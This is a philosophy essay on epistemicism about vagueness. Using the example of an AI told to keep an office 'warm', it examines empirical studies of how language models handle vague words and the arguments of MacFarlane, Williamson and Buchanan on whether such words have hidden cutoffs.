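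The models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent only a third of the time. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plainest question.

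GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, matched people best. Its answers to the plainest question accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered. With a threshold tuned on the human answers, it predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of the disputes, whereas always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. The other models were smaller, and many had been trained only to continue text. Much stronger models would probably answer more consistently and match people more closely, so these figures are weak evidence about what an AI could do.

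Purushothama and colleagues compare the models with the share of people who said "covered", and state that they assume no single correct interpretation. A perfect score would therefore show only that a model can predict the survey results. It would not show where the cutoff lies, because several rules for deriving one would fit those results equally well.

They also doubt that models learn about words from how people use them. A model may answer a question about the meaning of "landscaping" by drawing on dictionaries and online arguments about the word, which record what people say about language rather than how they use it. This difference matters for epistemicism because speakers are often wrong about their own usage.

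Another experiment found a similar split within the models. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 English speakers, who used a slider to rate how accurately a sentence such as "There are many apples in the image" described a picture. The 1,089 pictures showed 2 to 100 objects, and the sentences used "few", "a few", "some", "many" or "a lot of". As the number of objects increased, people rated "many" higher and "few" lower.

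Wong and colleagues compared these ratings with five models that take both pictures and text. They first measured how likely each model was to produce each sentence. The best model's probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.52 for "many" and 0.54 for "a lot of", where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Two models hardly distinguished between the five words. When they instead asked the models to rate the sentences from 0 to 100, the scores bunched at both ends of the scale and did not correspond to the probabilities.

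So even one model would not give us a single pattern of use. If it became more likely to produce "many" than "a few" at 30 apples, but began to rate "many" as accurate at 20, we would have to decide which number to use. Epistemicists face the same question about people, since what someone says unprompted and what they accept when asked are both part of the pattern of use.

### Consistency without a standard

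A model that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong, or the question may have no correct answer. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) studied how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, turns vague words into numbers. The model had to set the share of working time a group of employees would spend on a task, after an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". Tabach tried ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", over 6,620 runs.

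At a model's least random setting, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" each produced 50% in all 30 runs. "Moderately" usually produced 45%, and "drastically" 70%. These answers are much more consistent than any group of people would give, but that doesn't show that "slightly more" and "mildly more" mean exactly the same thing, or that both mean half. Tabach suggests that 50% may be a safe choice when a model can't determine how much change the user wants.

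When the instruction mentioned the current share, the model's choice depended more on that number than on the word. From 75%, it typically raised the share to 80% with all ten words. From 89%, it made no change for "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", but usually raised the share to about 91% for "drastically". Perhaps people would do something similar, since there is little room left for a substantial increase. Tabach had no human answers to compare with the model's, and such a comparison would have shown only how closely the model matches people.

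An AI told to make the office "slightly warmer" will have to choose a number, and it may choose the same one every time. That consistency would make the AI predictable, which is useful to the designer of the office heating, but it wouldn't be evidence that the AI had found out what "slightly" means.

### Measuring disagreement

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) propose a direct measure of vagueness for laws, contracts and policies. They ask a varied group of people whether a policy permits each of a set of cases. If a share p of the verdicts on a case are "yes", the disagreement is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The policy's score is the average over all the cases.

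In the invented survey of office workers, "keep the office warm" scores 0.36 at 19.0 degrees, where 10% say "warm", then 0.84, 1, 0.84 and 0.36 at the warmer temperatures, for an average of 0.68. Adding offices at 10 and 24 degrees, on which nearly everyone agrees, lowers the average to about 0.49. Dong and colleagues accept that the scores depend on the choice of cases and people and are meaningful only for comparing texts under the same conditions.

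The formula also gives a case the top score of 1 both when every person is torn and when half are sure of "yes" and half are sure of "no". Dong and colleagues show how to split the score into a part for indecision within people and a part for disagreement between them. Separating the two could be informative about borderline cases, because Williamson would expect careful speakers to be undecided, whereas Wright thinks two competent people can give opposite verdicts without either being at fault. But it would show only how people behave in such cases, not whether one of the verdicts was true.

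To make the method cheaper, Dong and colleagues used language models to simulate the people. They tested this on 20 university speech policies, some deliberately vague and some close to a precise legal test, with 30 American adults judging each policy. The simulated people's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the real people's. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much worse.

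Dong and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Clifford and others of written principles for AI systems, in which different interpreters of the same principles agreed only 73% of the time. More agreement would help make the systems predictable, but it could bring interpreters closer to the right answer only if a right answer exists.

### A test that does have right answers

James Grimmelmann and other critics of using AI to interpret contracts have made this objection in general terms, writing that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Arbel and Hoffman (2026) got round this problem in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real, signed contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to work out from the rest of the contract what the parties had agreed in that clause.

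In one contract, a rapper's agency had arranged a concert. Arbel and Hoffman made up the rest of the scenario, in which the rapper fell and was injured and the show did not take place. Readers chose among four answers to whether the agency still got its commission. A clause hidden from the readers said that it did, unless the show failed because of the agency's own gross negligence. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. People without legal training were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. Models also did well on more than a hundred other contracts.

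About two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and the rest from the particular wording. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right only about 60% of the time, but still more often than any group of people.

This is the best evidence here that an AI can recover what people meant from indirect signs, and do it better than experts. The recovery was possible because the parties had written the answer down before Arbel and Hoffman hid it. They limit their claim accordingly, because they think that where the parties disagreed about a point and left it open, there is no shared preference for a model to recover.

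No English speaker ever wrote down a cutoff for "warm", so the nearest test would use an invented word. Researchers could simulate 1,000 speakers who apply "blim" from exactly 20.4 degrees, apart from random errors, and ask an AI that had seen only their speech for the cutoff. A good AI would get very close. If the researchers secretly made the speakers 0.2 degrees too cautious on average, the AI would probably answer 20.6, and the researchers could mark it wrong. They could do so only because they had chosen the cutoff first and produced the speech from it, whereas nobody chose a cutoff for "warm" before people started using the word.

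Suppose instead that a survey of real speakers found nearly everyone calling 20.4 degrees warm and nearly nobody calling 20.3 warm. That would be good evidence of a cutoff at 20.4. But people would hardly ever hesitate or disagree over the word, so it would not be vague. Usage therefore gives clear evidence of a cutoff only for words that are not vague.

### What agreement among much stronger models would show

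Suppose five models, far stronger than any in these experiments, all put the cutoff for "warm" at 20.4 degrees, however the question is worded, and new versions trained from a different random start do the same. This would answer one doubt, since it would be evidence that the models could not easily have settled on another figure.

The models might agree because they all found a good reason for 20.4, or because they share a bias. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example of shared bias. Three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking regulations settled how to mark, everyone agreed. Where they did not, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, for example over whether leaving out the decisive legal citation should drop an answer into a lower band. Of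 the 26 models, 22 were at or near the majority's reading, although nothing in the regulations favoured it.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that language models tend to give one reading of a term that allows several, and that different models often give the same one. It treats this as a general risk that extends to vague words, where a model may put borderline cases under a crisp label and hide the fact that they are borderline. If people then adopted the label, usage would change to fit it.

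How much the agreement of the five models should persuade us depends on how likely they would be to agree if they were wrong. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that the right rule is a majority of well-informed judgments, which puts the cutoff at 20.4. Suppose also that if this rule is right, there is a 90% chance that the models would all settle on it. Because the rule is simple and attractive, there is perhaps an 80% chance that they would all settle on it even if it were wrong. Their agreement then raises our confidence only from 20% to 22%, since 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.64) is about 0.22. If the chance of their agreeing on it wrongly were 10%, our confidence would rise to 69%.

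To reduce that chance, one could compare models trained on separate collections of text by different methods. One could also slightly alter the use of "warm" in the training text and check that the models' figure moved by the right amount. This experiment is feasible and would show whether a model's figure follows changes in use, as Williamson's account of knowledge seems to require. But the AI that chose its rule by tossing a coin would pass too, whichever way the coin fell, because its figure also changes with use.

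The models' answers might also agree that "warm" has no cutoff. That would not settle the matter either, because most people who write about hidden cutoffs find them incredible, and the models would have been trained on what those people wrote.

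## Whether a designer's intention has such a boundary, and whether the designer could be told

Surveys and language models provide evidence of what a community means by "warm", but the designer who told the AI to keep the office warm wanted something in particular. Even if the AI never found the cutoff of the English word, it might know its designer very well, perhaps well enough to find the exact boundary of what that person meant.

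Williamson does not expect the boundary to be easier to find for one person than for a community, since people cannot survey all of their own "sprawling" use of a word either. One person also leaves less evidence. A designer who remarked on the warmth of an office three times a week for thirty years would have made about 4,700 remarks. Perhaps a few hundred of those would be about offices between 20 and 21 degrees, many from a time when the designer was younger and had a different job. The AI also cannot average out the designer's quirks, as it could with a billion speakers, because they are part of what it is trying to find. If it asks thousands of extra questions, the designer will get bored and answer mechanically, so the AI would have to predict what the designer would say in many possible situations. It would then need a rule for combining the predictions, and nobody knows that rule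 for one person or for a community.

### Two ways to want the office warm

People sometimes use a vague word and intend whatever it means. Someone can plan to reach a shop before it closes without knowing when it closes, and the plan has an exact boundary because the shop keeps exact hours. Similarly, "keep the office warm" might express an intention to keep the temperature at or above the public cutoff for "warm", even if the designer has no temperature in mind. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, grants that this much makes sense. Two people can know the same Manhattan street corner, one only as the corner with a certain pizzeria and the other by its street numbers. Likewise, the designer might think of a range of temperatures simply as the warm ones, while the AI thinks of the same range as 20.4 degrees and above.

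On this reading, the intention has a cutoff if and only if the English word "warm" has one. An AI that knew the word's cutoff would know exactly what satisfied the instruction.

The designer might instead mean "keep the office at what I count as warm". English usage is then only a clue to the boundary, which has to come from something about the designer, such as a decision or a settled habit of judgement.

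If the AI works out that the public cutoff for "warm" is 20.4 degrees and holds the office there, a designer who was aiming at the public cutoff has got what they asked for, even if the room feels chilly. Most designers would probably object that 20.4 is too cold, or wastefully hot, because they chose the word to get a comfortable office and didn't care where its public cutoff lies. A contract, however, binds people to the public meaning. A landlord who promises to keep a building warm is not excused by personally counting 15 degrees as warm.

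### MacFarlane's argument

The designer has to communicate the instruction to the AI, and MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, argues that what speakers communicate has no hidden cutoffs. He starts from Paul Grice's idea that to mean something by an utterance, you must intend your audience to recognise your intention. If you gasp at some news so that your boss will think you had not heard it, you have not meant anything by the gasp, because you do not want your boss to recognise your intention. A similar gasp can mean something if you use it ironically to tell a friend that the news is no surprise, since you want the friend to recognise that intention.

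Such intentions often fail. Someone who says "Mila saw one too", after a conversation about both a praying mantis and a centipede, may leave the hearer unsure which one Mila saw. But the speaker had one in mind and wanted the hearer to know which. MacFarlane puts the requirement in terms of the common ground, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's name for what the people in a conversation accept together. An assertion proposes a change to the common ground, and the speaker intends everyone to know what change it is, because otherwise they would each make a different one.

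This requirement alone is not a problem for epistemicism. You can tell me that the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building even if neither of us knows either building's height, because we both identify the relevant height as that of the Empire State Building. In the same way, a speaker and hearer could both identify the cutoff for "warm" as the cutoff for "warm", whatever it is. MacFarlane also allows that what counts as tall depends on a comparison class. A girl can be tall for a second-grader, and speakers usually have in mind a class that hearers can work out.

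His objection is that the comparison class does not settle what counts as large. He imagines eleven apples on a table, measuring 92, 85, 84, 83, 80, 75, 70, 68, 62, 57 and 52 millimetres across. If I ask for "the large apple", I take it for granted that only the 92-millimetre apple is large, but if I ask for "a few of the large apples", I take it for granted that there are several. MacFarlane's earlier paper *Vagueness as Indecision* adds a request for "the four large ones", which covers the apples down to 83 millimetres. The apples are the same each time, and nothing in the meaning of "large" makes one of these requests correct and the others mistaken. So if there is a cutoff on each occasion, it depends partly on what the speaker is doing, and "the cutoff for large apples" is not enough to identify it.

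"Warm" is flexible in the same way. "Get the office warm before the cleaners come" may call for 18 degrees, and "get it warm for the board" may call for 21.

An epistemicist could say that the hearer identifies the cutoff as the one the speaker intends, but MacFarlane answers that the speaker hardly ever intends one. A speaker may have decided to count American men over 195 centimetres as tall and those under 185 as not tall, and be undecided about a man of 192. Identifying the cutoff as the one that governs this conversation does not help either. If I say "That's a nice one" with no clue to which object I mean, you know that I mean the object I am referring to, but you have not understood me. MacFarlane concludes that, since neither speaker nor hearer can pick out the supposed cutoff, a theory of how people communicate should do without it. He objects in the same way to theories that replace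 the cutoff with two hidden boundaries or a hidden scale of degrees, since those would be even harder for people to agree on.

MacFarlane also draws evidence from how people talk. If we can see a baseball but cannot measure it, we might say that the 80-millimetre apple is probably as large as the ball. But if we know the apple's exact size and are asked whether it is large, we are more likely to say that we could count it as large, or that we can't decide. This is how people talk when they have a decision to make, whereas an epistemicist should expect them to talk as if they didn't know a fact.

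He borrows a further point from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. Suppose Sam is a borderline case of "tall", "bald", "smart" and "funny". If being undecided were like being 50% sure of a hidden fact, and the four were independent, we should be only about 6% sure that Sam is all four. In fact people are about as undecided about the four together as about each one. Now suppose an AI treats the designer's wishes as facts to be estimated, and is told to keep the office warm, quiet, bright and tidy. If the office were a borderline case of each, the AI would be 94% sure that it had failed, but the designer would not see it that way. This evidence is only suggestive, because people are also bad at multiplying probabilities about ordinary facts.

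### Plans that leave the temperature open

MacFarlane thinks that someone who calls an apple large is partly expressing a plan for using the word. He takes this idea from Allan Gibbard, who uses it to explain claims about what one ought to do. A plan can leave things open. I might plan to go to Berlin without deciding between the train and the bus, and when I later choose the bus, I have not changed my mind or discovered what my plan was all along. MacFarlane represents such a plan by the set of all the completely detailed plans that fit it. If the designer has called 21 degrees warm and 18 not warm, some of these plans start "warm" at 18.5 and others at 20.9, and none of them is the designer's real plan.

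Facts and plans can be hard to separate. Suppose the designer has called an office at 20.0 degrees warm, and then says that the Leeds office was warm yesterday, when its thermometer was broken. The AI knows only that the Leeds office was between 19.7 and 20.3 degrees. From the remark, it can rule out certain combinations of temperature and boundary, such as an office at 19.8 with "warm" starting at 19.9. It can't conclude that the office was at least 20.0, because the designer would not take the remark back on learning that the temperature was 19.8. It also can't conclude that "warm" now starts lower, since the office might have been at 20.2. If the AI later learns from another record that the office was at 19.8, it can conclude that the designer now counts 19.8 as warm. MacFarlane makes this point with an apple that is hard to measure by eye.

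On MacFarlane's view, there is an exact boundary between the temperatures the designer has settled on calling warm and those still open, and the designer may not know where it is. In this example it is at 19.8 degrees. MacFarlane calls ignorance of such boundaries innocuous, because we understand where they come from and could find them by measuring. A good thermometer and a log of the designer's remarks would be enough to find this one. But it is not a cutoff for "warm", since the designer has not decided about offices below 19.8 degrees and may yet call them warm.

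The boundary may be less tidy than this suggests. If the designer called Leeds warm while thinking about something else, or soon forgot having said it, it would be unclear whether the remark had settled anything.

### Replies for the epistemicist

Grice's idea applies to people trying to be understood. A designer who sets the controls and tells nobody also has an intention, but does not need anyone to recognise it. MacFarlane's other claim, that people seldom have an exact threshold in mind, also applies to this designer.

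An epistemicist can accept that claim and deny that it matters. If Williamson is right, dispositions the designer has never thought about help to fix what the designer means, so the designer's "warm" could have a cutoff even though they never had a temperature in mind. It is harder to explain how a hearer could grasp an instruction with such a cutoff. Unlike the hearer of "That's a nice one", the AI knows a good deal, for instance that 24 degrees is fine and 10 is not. MacFarlane considers a similar case in *Vagueness as Indecision*. You hear that Bill called the police while Susan was "thus engaged", and you can tell only that she was either tying up a burglar or cleaning a room, so you have at best partly understood. The epistemicist can answer that the difference between those two activities matters to anyone who wonders why Bill called the police, whereas the difference between 20.3 and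 20.4 degrees hardly ever matters to anyone. Perhaps a speaker and hearer need to share only as much of the meaning as the conversation requires.

That seems a good answer, but it concedes that the exact cutoff plays no part in communication. The epistemicist can accept this, because the main argument for cutoffs came from classical logic, not from how people talk. But MacFarlane thinks he can also keep classical logic. Every completely detailed plan puts the line somewhere, so we can accept that there is a last warm office in the series without accepting any particular office as the last. He compares this with accepting that someone committed a murder before we have settled on a suspect. The comparison is limited, since in the murder case there is a culprit to find.

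Buchanan (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, argues against the requirement that hearers recognise exactly what a speaker means. Chet tells Tim before a party that every beer is in the bucket. He might mean every beer they bought at the shop, every beer in the apartment or every beer for the guests, and the bucket might be the one in the yard or the one full of ice. Each of these readings would be true under different conditions. Chet need not have chosen between them, and he could not expect Tim to identify a particular one, yet Tim understands him and finds the beer.

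Buchanan argues that MacFarlane's plans do not solve this problem. Suppose Chet's state of mind fits exactly one set of detailed plans, on which "every beer" covers the beer from the shop, the guests' beer and any other beer in the apartment. Tim wrongly believes the attic holds a secret emergency supply, so he thinks Chet is excluding some of the apartment's beer. Tim has arrived at a different set of plans, yet nothing has gone wrong in the conversation. The same happens with "tall" and "warm". The designer could mean warm for an office, warm for an old building or warm for people who sit still all day, and would probably say "yes, that" to whichever the AI suggested.

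If Buchanan is right, speakers and hearers need not share any one exact meaning, so MacFarlane cannot exclude hidden cutoffs on the ground that they are not shared. But Buchanan also concludes that in such cases the speaker does not assert any single thing, and that we should think instead of a cloud of candidates. This leaves the epistemicist without a single cutoff for the AI to find. Perhaps "warm for an office" starts at 20.4 degrees and "warm for an old building" at 20.1. An AI could know both figures and still be unable to say which was the instruction's cutoff, because the designer did not mean one rather than the other.

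Schiffer (2017), in *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning*, argues that Grice's programme fails because nearly everything people mean is vague, and that every existing rival fails for the same reason. If he is right, this undermines MacFarlane's starting point. It also leaves epistemicists without a worked-out account of what it is for someone to mean something vague, and they would need one to show that the designer's intention has its own cutoff.

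### If the AI never finds the cutoff

Suppose the designer does not care whether the office is at 20.3 or 20.4 degrees. The cutoff for "warm" is 20.4, and the AI will never find it. To be safe, the AI keeps the office at 20.7. If each tenth of a degree costs £40 a year, the designer pays £120 a year more than the cheapest warm office would cost, which looks like a loss due to ignorance.

But a designer who wanted to save money would not want the AI to stop at 20.4. If 20.3 is just as good, they would rather have 20.3 and another £40, even though the office would no longer be warm. The AI needs to know how much the designer minds the cold, which it cannot learn from the cutoff. The designer cannot be indifferent at every step, since 140 steps of a tenth of a degree lead from 24.0 to 10.0, and the designer would mind that drop very much. If each step makes the office slightly worse, the AI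 should compare that small loss with £40. The best temperature might be 19.6 or 21.2, and a better theory of the word "warm" would not change it.

Williams's *Vagueness as Indecision* (2016), which shares its title with a paper by MacFarlane, explores the idea that being unsure whether a borderline thing is red or tall is being unsure whether to treat it as red or tall. On this view, a designer who has decided to treat 20.3 and 20.4 alike has nothing left to be unsure about. An epistemicist would say that the designer is still ignorant of a fact, but has no reason to look for it.

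The landlord who promised to keep the building warm does have a reason to care about the exact cutoff for "warm". If the building is at 20.35 degrees, both the landlord and the tenants may want to know whether the promise has been kept. The exact cutoff matters to people who have committed themselves to a word, and these are the people whose intentions aim at its public cutoff.

### Learning the cutoff from the AI

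MacFarlane asks what difference the location of a cutoff could make if we could never know it. Perhaps an AI could know it and tell us. Barney, the omniscient speaker, could tell his neighbours the cutoff for "rich", and Domosławski thinks they would then know it, because hearing it from the person who holds the meaning steady is a safe method. If Barney announced his scheme but not the figure, they would presumably stop treating "rich" as vague and treat it like a word with an undiscovered natural boundary. An AI that said it knew the cutoff for "warm" but withheld it would put the designer in much the same position.

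An AI that has only discovered the cutoff measures it, as a thermometer measures temperature, but unlike Barney does not keep it fixed. The designer can still learn the cutoff from the AI, provided that if the cutoff had been 20.5, the AI would have reported 20.5 and the designer would have believed it. But if knowledge requires metalinguistic safety, what the designer learns can go out of date, just as an AI's old survey of use can. Luck can also prevent the designer from knowing the cutoff. If the designer could just as easily have bought a rival assistant that confidently reported 20.6, the designer's belief that the cutoff is 20.4 is not safe, even though the AI that reported it knows.

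The designer must also be able to tell that the AI is talking about the same thing, which we might be unable to do with Williamson's hard-wired creatures. Williamson's more familiar example is "furze" and "gorse", two names for one kind of shrub, which we may suppose mean exactly the same. Someone can learn either name without the other, and people could easily have used one of them a little more generously, so that it covered slightly earlier ancestors of the plant. Speakers cannot rule this out. So although it is definite that all furze is furze, it is not definite that all furze is gorse.

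If the AI's "warm" is related to the designer's as "gorse" is to "furze", the designer may hear a truth about the AI's word and be unable to apply it to their own. The AI can avoid this problem by talking about the designer's word, as in "Your word 'warm', as you use it for offices, applies from 20.4 degrees." The designer understands the number, knows which word the AI means, and can conclude that 20.4 degrees is warm. So the difference in vocabulary need not stop the designer from learning the cutoff, if they have good enough reason to believe the AI.

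Kerr and Scharp expect people to want an explanation before they believe an AI's verdict on a vague word. Suppose someone calls a wall mauve and their "Ultimate Dictionary" app contradicts them. The speaker could give in, refuse to trust an app on the matter, insist that the wall ought to count as mauve and go on calling it that, or ask for a reason. Kerr and Scharp imagine an "Explain Answer" button that runs SHAP, a method that measures how much each input contributed to a program's answer.

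An example shows what such an explanation would contain. Suppose a program estimates how likely people are to call an office warm. Its estimate is 40% with no information about the office, 52% given only the temperature, 44% given only the humidity, and 60% given both. Temperature adds 12 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 14. Humidity adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its credit is 6. The two credits add up to the 20-point difference between 40% and 60%.

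The SHAP breakdown explains why the program gave 60%, but not why 60% is enough for the office to be warm. A program that required 70% would give the same breakdown and classify the office as not warm. Kerr and Scharp are right that such explanations could make people more willing to trust an AI, but SHAP doesn't explain the cutoff, which is the part of the answer that most needs defending. Knowledge doesn't always require an explanation. People learn the temperature from thermometers without knowing how they work, but other instruments have confirmed those readings, and nothing comparable can confirm a cutoff.

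### When the report moves the cutoff

An AI that tells people where "warm" begins is also using the word, and the people who believe it may change how they speak. The toy majority rule shows how large the effect could be. As before, the temperatures at which people start to call an office warm are spread evenly from 17.4 to 23.4 degrees, which puts the cutoff at 20.4. The AI mistakenly announces 20.6, and one speaker in sixteen, drawn evenly from across the range, adopts that figure. The speakers who keep their old usage and would say "warm" by 20.6 make up 15/16 × 3.2/6 of all speakers, which is exactly a half. The converts also start to say "warm" at 20.6, which creates a majority and moves the cutoff to 20.6, so the AI's figure is now correct.

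If a quarter of speakers followed the AI, it could announce any figure between 19.4 and 21.4 degrees and be right by the time they had changed their usage. It would know the cutoff, as Barney does, because it would be deciding where the cutoff was. An AI with fewer followers would have to predict how its own report would change usage, and give the figure that would be correct afterwards. If the AI announces the true figure of 20.4 and many people adopt it, the cutoff stays where it is, but the word becomes less vague because fewer people disagree about the cutoff.

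With a single designer, the effect is stronger. Suppose the AI says, "You meant 20.4," and the designer thinks for a moment and agrees. The designer may have remembered something, but more likely they have just made a decision. On MacFarlane's view, people who settle on an exact line are deciding on it, and it did not govern their conversation before. A defender of hidden thresholds would have to show that the designer would have resisted 20.3 or 20.5, but most people in that position would probably have agreed to any of the three numbers.

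Ball, in *Relativism, Metasemantics, and the Future*, suggests another way a late answer could be correct. He argues that what an assertion or belief is about depends partly on later events, including whether the speaker takes the assertion back. If this is also true of instructions, the designer's agreement today helps determine what they meant last year. An AI that knew everything up to the moment of the instruction might then be unable to work out the instruction's exact meaning, because some of what fixes that meaning had not happened yet. It would have to predict the designer's later remarks, including their replies to its own questions.

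### Drawing a line instead

The designer can avoid all this by stipulating a line at 19.5 degrees. Whether this changes the subject depends on what the instruction meant. If the instruction referred to the public cutoff, and that cutoff is 20.4, the stipulation does change the subject, because one person cannot change what an English word means by announcing a new meaning. An office at 20.0 did not comply before the stipulation and does comply after it, although its temperature is the same.

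If the designer was expressing an unfinished plan of their own, the announcement finishes the plan. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane imagines a supervisor in an apple-sorting plant who declares that an 84-millimetre apple is large and an 83-millimetre apple is medium. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore would say that the supervisor was using "large" in a special technical sense, as when officials decided that ketchup counts as a vegetable for school lunches. But MacFarlane points out that it is natural to add that ketchup isn't really a vegetable, while it would be odd to add that the 83-millimetre apple isn't really medium.

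The same test works on the designer's line. Nobody would protest that an office at 19.6 degrees isn't warm, except perhaps an epistemicist who thought they knew the cutoff. If the designer had put the line at 12 degrees, everybody would protest. So a line drawn among the borderline cases can make an intention more exact, but one drawn among the clear cases replaces it with a different intention.

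### Judges and vague laws

Judges, like the AI, have to act on vague words that somebody else chose. Suppose a law requires employers to keep offices warm, and an inspector finds one at 20.0 degrees. Hundreds of legislators voted for the law, for different reasons, and few of them can have had a temperature in mind, so it would be hopeless to look for the legislature's own threshold. If the law has an exact cutoff, it must be the one set by the public meaning of "warm". This fits the practice of courts that look for the ordinary meaning of words.

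But a legislature may have wanted to leave the line open. MacFarlane cites the philosopher Jamie Tappenden for cases in which legislators or judges deliberately avoid drawing a line too early, so that later decisions can benefit from experience. He compares this to a college admissions office that wants to admit between 90 and 100 students. The office begins with the clear cases and does not set an exact combination of grades and test scores, because it cannot tell how many students a given line would admit until it has read the files. If the legislature left "warm" open for reasons like these, an AI that announced the public cutoff would not help the court carry out the legislature's wishes. The court would do better to ask what the law is for and how much a warmer office would cost.

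Suppose the court decides that 20.0 degrees is warm enough. Employers then know that an office at 20.0 complies, and lawyers can argue about 19.5. On MacFarlane's account, the court has moved the boundary between the settled cases and the open ones. According to an epistemicist, the court has also got the law either right or wrong, and if the cutoff is 20.4, the court is wrong, though nobody will be able to show this.

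On the epistemicist's account, if the cutoff is 20.4, an employer who kept the office at 20.3 broke the law and could not have known it. A fine would seem unfair, but it would seem equally unfair to fine the employer under a line that the court drew afterwards, so fairness does not favour either account. An AI that could announce the cutoff in advance would solve the employer's problem, but so would a regulation that set the minimum at 19.5 degrees, which would be much easier to produce.

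A legislature has to vote to issue or authorise such a regulation, and courts often have to decide without one. The office AI is better placed than a court because it can ask the designer whether 20 degrees will do.
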